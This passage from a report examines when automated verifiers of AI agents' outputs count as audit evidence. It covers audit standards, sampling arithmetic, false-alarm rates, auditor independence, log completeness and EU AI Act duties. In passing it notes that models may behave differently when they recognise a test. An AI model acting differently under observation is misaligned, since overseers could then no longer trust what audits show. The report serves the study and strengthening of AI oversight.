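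The engines' software was probably not at fault. The researchers' provisional labels had also called for review in 30 cases where the two annotators would have allowed the action. The rule writers were apparently more cautious than the annotators, and the engines applied that caution consistently. More specific rules might allow many of those 30 actions without also allowing dangerous ones, but someone with authority over the policy would have to decide that. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system only enforces the rules that an organisation has chosen to encode. They say explicitly that it doesn't determine whether the organisation complies with the law.

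## When is a verifier's verdict good enough as audit evidence?

An organisation that has encoded its rules well may still have to convince an outsider that its agent followed them. It can offer the verdicts of its automated checks, but "compliance-grade" evidence has no settled definition. A check can give the correct verdict on every case it runs on and still be poor evidence, for example if it never ran on half the cases. Auditors of company accounts have long dealt with similar problems, and their standards provide most of a workable definition.

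The main US standard on audit evidence is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. It requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Auditors need more evidence when risk is higher, but they can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. Running an unreliable verifier a hundred times on the same output would therefore add very little. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must also be able to understand from the file what the auditors did and found.

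For AI, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for the bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. It has clauses on impartiality, conflicts of interest, auditors' competence and the choice of audit criteria. Taken together, these standards suggest four conditions for relying on a verifier's verdict:

- the criteria are explicit, and someone fixed them before seeing the results;
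- the evidence is sufficient and reliable enough for the particular conclusion;
- whoever produces the verdict is independent of the agent and its operator;
- another party can re-examine the record.

This definition is an analogy, because the PCAOB wrote its standards for financial audits and ISO/IEC 42006 concerns management systems. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is also revising ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment, and its work plan (IAASB, 2026) schedules the final standards for the end of 2027.

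### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an investment firm's agent writes 100,000 client recommendations in a year. An auditor draws 299 of them at random, checks each against the firm's rules and finds no violations. If 1% of the recommendations broke a rule, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%.

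That conclusion still allows for nearly 1,000 violations. A claim that the rate is below 0.1% would need a clean sample of 2,995. If the auditor finds one violation, the sample has to grow to 473 to support the original claim that the rate is below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor would recognise every violation in the sample. If $v$ is the violation rate to rule out and $d$ is the share of violations that the auditor or verifier detects, a clean sample of $n$ outputs is large enough when

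$$(1-vd)^n \le 0.05.$$

With $v$ at 1%, a verifier that detects 90% of violations needs a clean sample of 332, and one that detects half needs 598. A larger sample can't help with a kind of violation that the verifier never detects.

The sample also has to be random. Auditors may examine items because they look suspicious or involve large sums, but under the PCAOB standard they can't project those results to the whole population. Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of a company's work either, so an agent's pass rate on them can't establish how often it breaks the company's rules. If the company switches to a new model in July, a sample from the first half of the year is evidence only about the old model.

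Sampling outputs from ordinary use also largely avoids a problem with testing, which is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The same standard warns of a similar problem with people, who may perform a process differently when an auditor is watching, and this limits what observation can prove.

### Most alarms are false when violations are rare

A random sample estimates how common violations are but finds few of them. An automated verifier can check every output. Suppose 0.5% of the 100,000 recommendations break a rule, and the verifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant outputs:

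| | Verifier flags | Verifier clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **No violation** | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

The verifier classifies 98% of the outputs correctly, but only 18% of its flags are correct. A firm that treated every flag as a violation would report nearly five times as many violations as actually occurred, and might penalise or retrain an agent for violations it didn't commit.

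The same verifier is useful for screening. Reviewers could find 90% of the violations by reading only the 2,440 flagged outputs, about 2.4% of the total. About one in 2,000 of the outputs it clears contains a violation, compared with one in 200 of all outputs.

The auditor could also estimate the violation rate from the share of outputs flagged, using the earlier correction for known verifier errors. That gives $(0.0244-0.02)/(0.90-0.02)$, or 0.5%, which is the true rate. But if the auditor believed that the verifier wrongly flags 2.2% of compliant outputs instead of 2%, the estimate would drop to about 0.27%. When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can nearly halve the estimate.

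It is safer for people to review all the flagged outputs and then check a random sample of the cleared ones. A sample of 299 cleared outputs would contain no violations about 86% of the time, compared with 22% for a sample of the same size from all outputs. Finding no violations would show that fewer than 1% of cleared outputs are violations, whatever the verifier's error rates, as long as the reviewers can recognise violations themselves.

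### How to show that a verifier rarely misses

The same arithmetic applies to testing the verifier. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of violations, an auditor needs 299 representative bad outputs, and the verifier has to catch all of them. Showing that it misses fewer than 10% takes 29 such outputs, again with all of them caught.

If only 0.5% of outputs contain a violation, people would have to read about 60,000 random outputs to find 299 real violations. Developers therefore tend to construct bad outputs, for instance by altering good ones, but an agent's real mistakes may be subtler or of a different kind. In the network experiment described earlier, the rule-based checker caught all 24 altered dossiers. Even if those had been independent and representative cases, which they weren't, a checker that misses almost 12% of violations could have produced the same result.

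An auditor can rely less on such tests when the verifier is a program that checks a decidable rule. If the rule is that a disclosure must come within three business days, the auditor can read the program and try difficult cases, such as a disclosure on the fourth day or one that spans a public holiday. The auditor learns much more about the program this way than from 299 ordinary disclosures. The remaining risk is mostly in the data, such as a wrongly recorded date. Nobody can inspect a language model's judgement this way, so auditors have to measure its error rate by testing.

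### How independent is the auditor?

Professional codes define an auditor's independence in terms of people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too narrow when the audited system is an AI agent, and especially when another agent helps to audit it. Their protocol, first released in September 2026, grades three aspects of independence from 0 to 3:

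| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do auditor and agent share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model family and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone signs them |
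| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No trained model and no data path | Only someone who breaks the hardware that vouches for the records |

A company that won't disclose what its agent is built from can score at most 1 in the second column, because Ghanem and Al-Bander don't count unknown components as independent.

Shared components matter because they make the auditor and the agent miss the same things. If each misses a share $m$ of faults and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, both miss a share

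$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of faults, and the auditor catches 80% of those that got past the agent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and the auditor catches only 40% of those that got past the agent. Adding more auditors with the same weaknesses helps little, as with panels of LLM judges that are equivalent to only a few independent judges.

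A second check with the same blind spots can even leave the firm worse off. If it missed the same 50 violations in the example above and wrongly flagged another 2,000 outputs, the firm would have 2,000 more cases to review and just as many undetected violations.

Building the verifier from different components than the agent makes their errors less correlated, but may not make them independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A coded checker shares no language model with the agent, but it may read its data through the same faulty connection. The checker's author may also have misunderstood the rule in the same way as the agent's developers.

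Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure comes from a model whose parameters they chose, and nobody has measured it. The modeled audit uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of an agent's misses have a cause that the second agent shares, so the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. They assume the internal team reports 60% of those catches, which leaves 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out any faults that the human auditors find themselves.

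An audit report should state all three grades, because the overall grade can rank a more effective audit below a less effective one. The protocol sets the overall grade to the lowest of the three, on the grounds that someone seeking an undeserved good result will attack the weakest point. In the model, an internal team with different components and strong records gets an overall grade of 1, below the suggested minimum for high-risk systems. Yet in the worst case that team detects 51.6% of faults, compared with 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on everything. These percentages, like the 5.9%, are hypothetical and only illustrate the problem.

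### An intact log can be incomplete

A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a log since it was signed, but not that the log is complete. Suppose the investment firm's agent makes 100,000 recommendations, and 400 times it crashes after sending the recommendation but before logging it. The log of the other 99,600 would still be authentic, and a perfect verifier would judge every entry correctly. But if the agent crashed because it had skipped a required step, the verifier would miss 400 violations.

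Ghanem and Al-Bander report a case from a company that runs verification systems. It kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses and recorded a digest of each page, a short code that changes if the content does. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digest of a truncated page is valid, but it is evidence only about the part the software read.

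They therefore want each important record to include its scope, meaning whether the reading finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. They keep this separate from the grades for independence because protecting a record better against tampering doesn't fill gaps in it. A company could misstate the scope, so an auditor has to test it.

The PCAOB standard already requires financial auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that it is. To test an agent's log for completeness, an auditor could take a source outside the log, such as the email server's list of sent messages, and check that each message appears in the log. Checking the log's entries against the server's list would catch invented entries but not omitted ones.

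Even a complete, well-protected log of an agent's outputs may lack the facts needed to judge them. Many compliance rules have the form "if X, do Y". Shergadwala left such rules out of his experiment on LLM judges because, when Y is missing, a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether X was false or the agent ignored the rule. For example, if a recommendation contains no conflict-of-interest disclosure, the verifier needs a record of the firm's interests to know whether the agent should have included one.

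### Records that another auditor can check

A second auditor cannot check a verdict of "compliant" without a record of how the verifier reached it. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for this record. The record includes the agent's claim, the source and procedure the verifier used, who checked the claim and when, and the result. It also has a digest of the source, so a later auditor can detect whether the source has changed.

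How closely an auditor can reproduce a verifier's verdict depends on the claim being checked. If an agent reports a lab value, a program can compare it with the lab record and will get the same result every time. If the agent concludes that a patient meets a guideline, the check may need a language model. Commercial models can give different answers to identical inputs, partly because providers update them without notice. An auditor can rerun such a check to see whether the verdict changes, but if it does, the rerun doesn't show which verdict was right.

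Such a record can show that the agent used the right lab value and cited a real guideline, but Kadaboina doesn't claim that it can prove a diagnosis or a credit decision correct. His format also can't stop someone from inventing the source itself, so it depends on records that the agent and its operator don't control.

Shergadwala found that a language model's stated reasons can change between runs, so its written explanation is a poor substitute for such a record. The audit file should at least include the exact inputs and the model version.

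Detailed records can also expose problems that a pass hides. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts a format from cybersecurity and tests it on a credit-scoring model. One check requires the ratio of positive-outcome rates between men and women to be above 0.80. The summary gives 0.818, which passes, but the group rates in the same paper, 35.16% and 27.68%, give 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may describe different parts of the data. An auditor would need the underlying numbers to notice the discrepancy and find out why.

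The format also has a field for the reason behind each threshold, which is useful because a program can apply a threshold of 0.80 correctly even if 0.80 is unsuitable. The lead researcher works for Venturalítica, the company that develops the software. The tests show that the software can produce valid files, but they do not show whether auditors or regulators would accept them.

### What the law asks for

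Compliance audits can examine an organisation, an AI system or an individual decision, and evidence about one may be weak evidence about the others. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management of AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 is for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certified company can still produce a recommendation that breaks the rules, and 299 compliant recommendations don't show that the company would notice if its next model behaved worse.

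The EU AI Act mostly regulates systems. For high-risk uses such as credit scoring, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list duties that include automatic, traceable logs (Article 12), demonstrated accuracy and robustness (Article 15), monitoring once the system is on the market (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73). They note that the Act doesn't provide an executable format for the evidence. When they wrote, the first harmonised European standard was still a draft, so following it didn't yet give companies a presumption of compliance.

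Ghanem and Al-Bander read Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring logs but not requiring that tampering be detectable. Article 43 provides for two kinds of assessment before a system goes on the market, one by the provider and one by an outside body, but doesn't address whether the assessor's tools share components with the system. A log could therefore satisfy the Act and still be weak evidence in a dispute. These are researchers' summaries, so a company preparing for an audit should consult the articles themselves.

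The amendments adopted in June 2026 also postpone the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, to December 2, 2027. The date for AI systems covered by Annex I is August 2, 2028.

A law that requires independent audits can still miss things that matter when the auditor is an AI. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the law defines an independent auditor only by who controls the auditor. An outside firm could meet that definition and still use a model from the same family as the hiring tool's.

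Other duties apply to each decision. Kadaboina notes that US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so they can't just tell applicants that the model rejected them.

Kadaboina goes further and claims that a long list of US and EU rules all require a record of each decision that an outside auditor can re-execute. His table doesn't support a claim this strong. For example, it describes a US rule against discrimination in healthcare as requiring evidence of "reasonable efforts", which a company might show without such a record. He also acknowledges that it is an open legal question whether a check that auditors can replay, but not reproduce exactly, would meet any of these rules' standards of evidence.

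### Which conclusions can rest on a verifier?

The evidence supports three uses of verifiers in audits. The first is screening, in which the verifier blocks or flags outputs and people review the flags. Screening works even if most flags are wrong, as long as reviewers can keep up and the firm checks a sample of the outputs the verifier cleared.

Auditors can also use verifiers to select outputs for review, such as those on which two checks disagree or those that resemble past violations. This helps auditors find problems, but they still need a random sample to estimate how common the problems are.

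The strongest use of a verifier is to check a decidable rule across a whole population. The PCAOB standard lists effective automation as one reason to test every item instead of a sample. If the auditor has tested the program and the completeness of its data, nobody needs to reread 100,000 disclosures to confirm that their dates are in order. A person still has to investigate the exceptions and decide whether the test as a whole supports the conclusion.

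Other rules need interpretation. A language model can suggest which conflicts of interest look material, but a clean result shows only that the model found none. Someone with authority over the rule has to decide what "material" means and settle disputed cases. The standard also requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve contradictions, such as when the verifier clears a transaction but a client's email suggests that he never consented.

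The final opinion should also come from a person. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol requires a named human with the authority to withhold it. They say this is in line with what UK and US audit regulators expect when auditors use generative AI. But that person's signature is of little value if they have looked only at a dashboard of passes.

### The case for wider automation

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they are slow. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 recommendations would take almost 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. If those reviewers missed 20% of violations, they would overlook 100 of the 500, twice as many as the verifier in the example. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. If they wrongly dismissed a tenth of the 450 correct flags, undetected violations would rise from 50 to 95.

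Requiring a human to decide every case could therefore make an audit worse. It could also give a false sense of safety, as when the web-task annotators described earlier overlooked an error that the automated judge had caught. For rules that need some interpretation but come up thousands of times, a well-tested language model might reasonably make the first decision, with people reviewing a random sample and any appeals.

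Regulators have been receptive to automation but have found problems with how audit firms use it. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* quotes Erica Williams, then the board's chair, as saying that such analysis could be an effective way to obtain persuasive evidence. She added that inspectors had found firms failing to properly evaluate the company's data or the items their tools identified. The amendments, published in the Federal Register (2024), specify what auditors should consider when investigating such items. In the UK, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, a regulator's review found that the six largest audit firms didn't formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

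That lack of monitoring is a better argument against wider automation today than a general preference for human judgement. A firm could address it by having the verifier and the usual reviewers independently assess the same random outputs. Experts who know neither verdict should then settle the disagreements and check some of the outputs on which both agreed, in case both were wrong. If the verifier missed fewer violations than the reviewers, at a tolerable rate of false alarms, the firm would have good reason to let it decide routine cases. The firm would need to repeat the comparison after changing the agent, the verifier or the rules.
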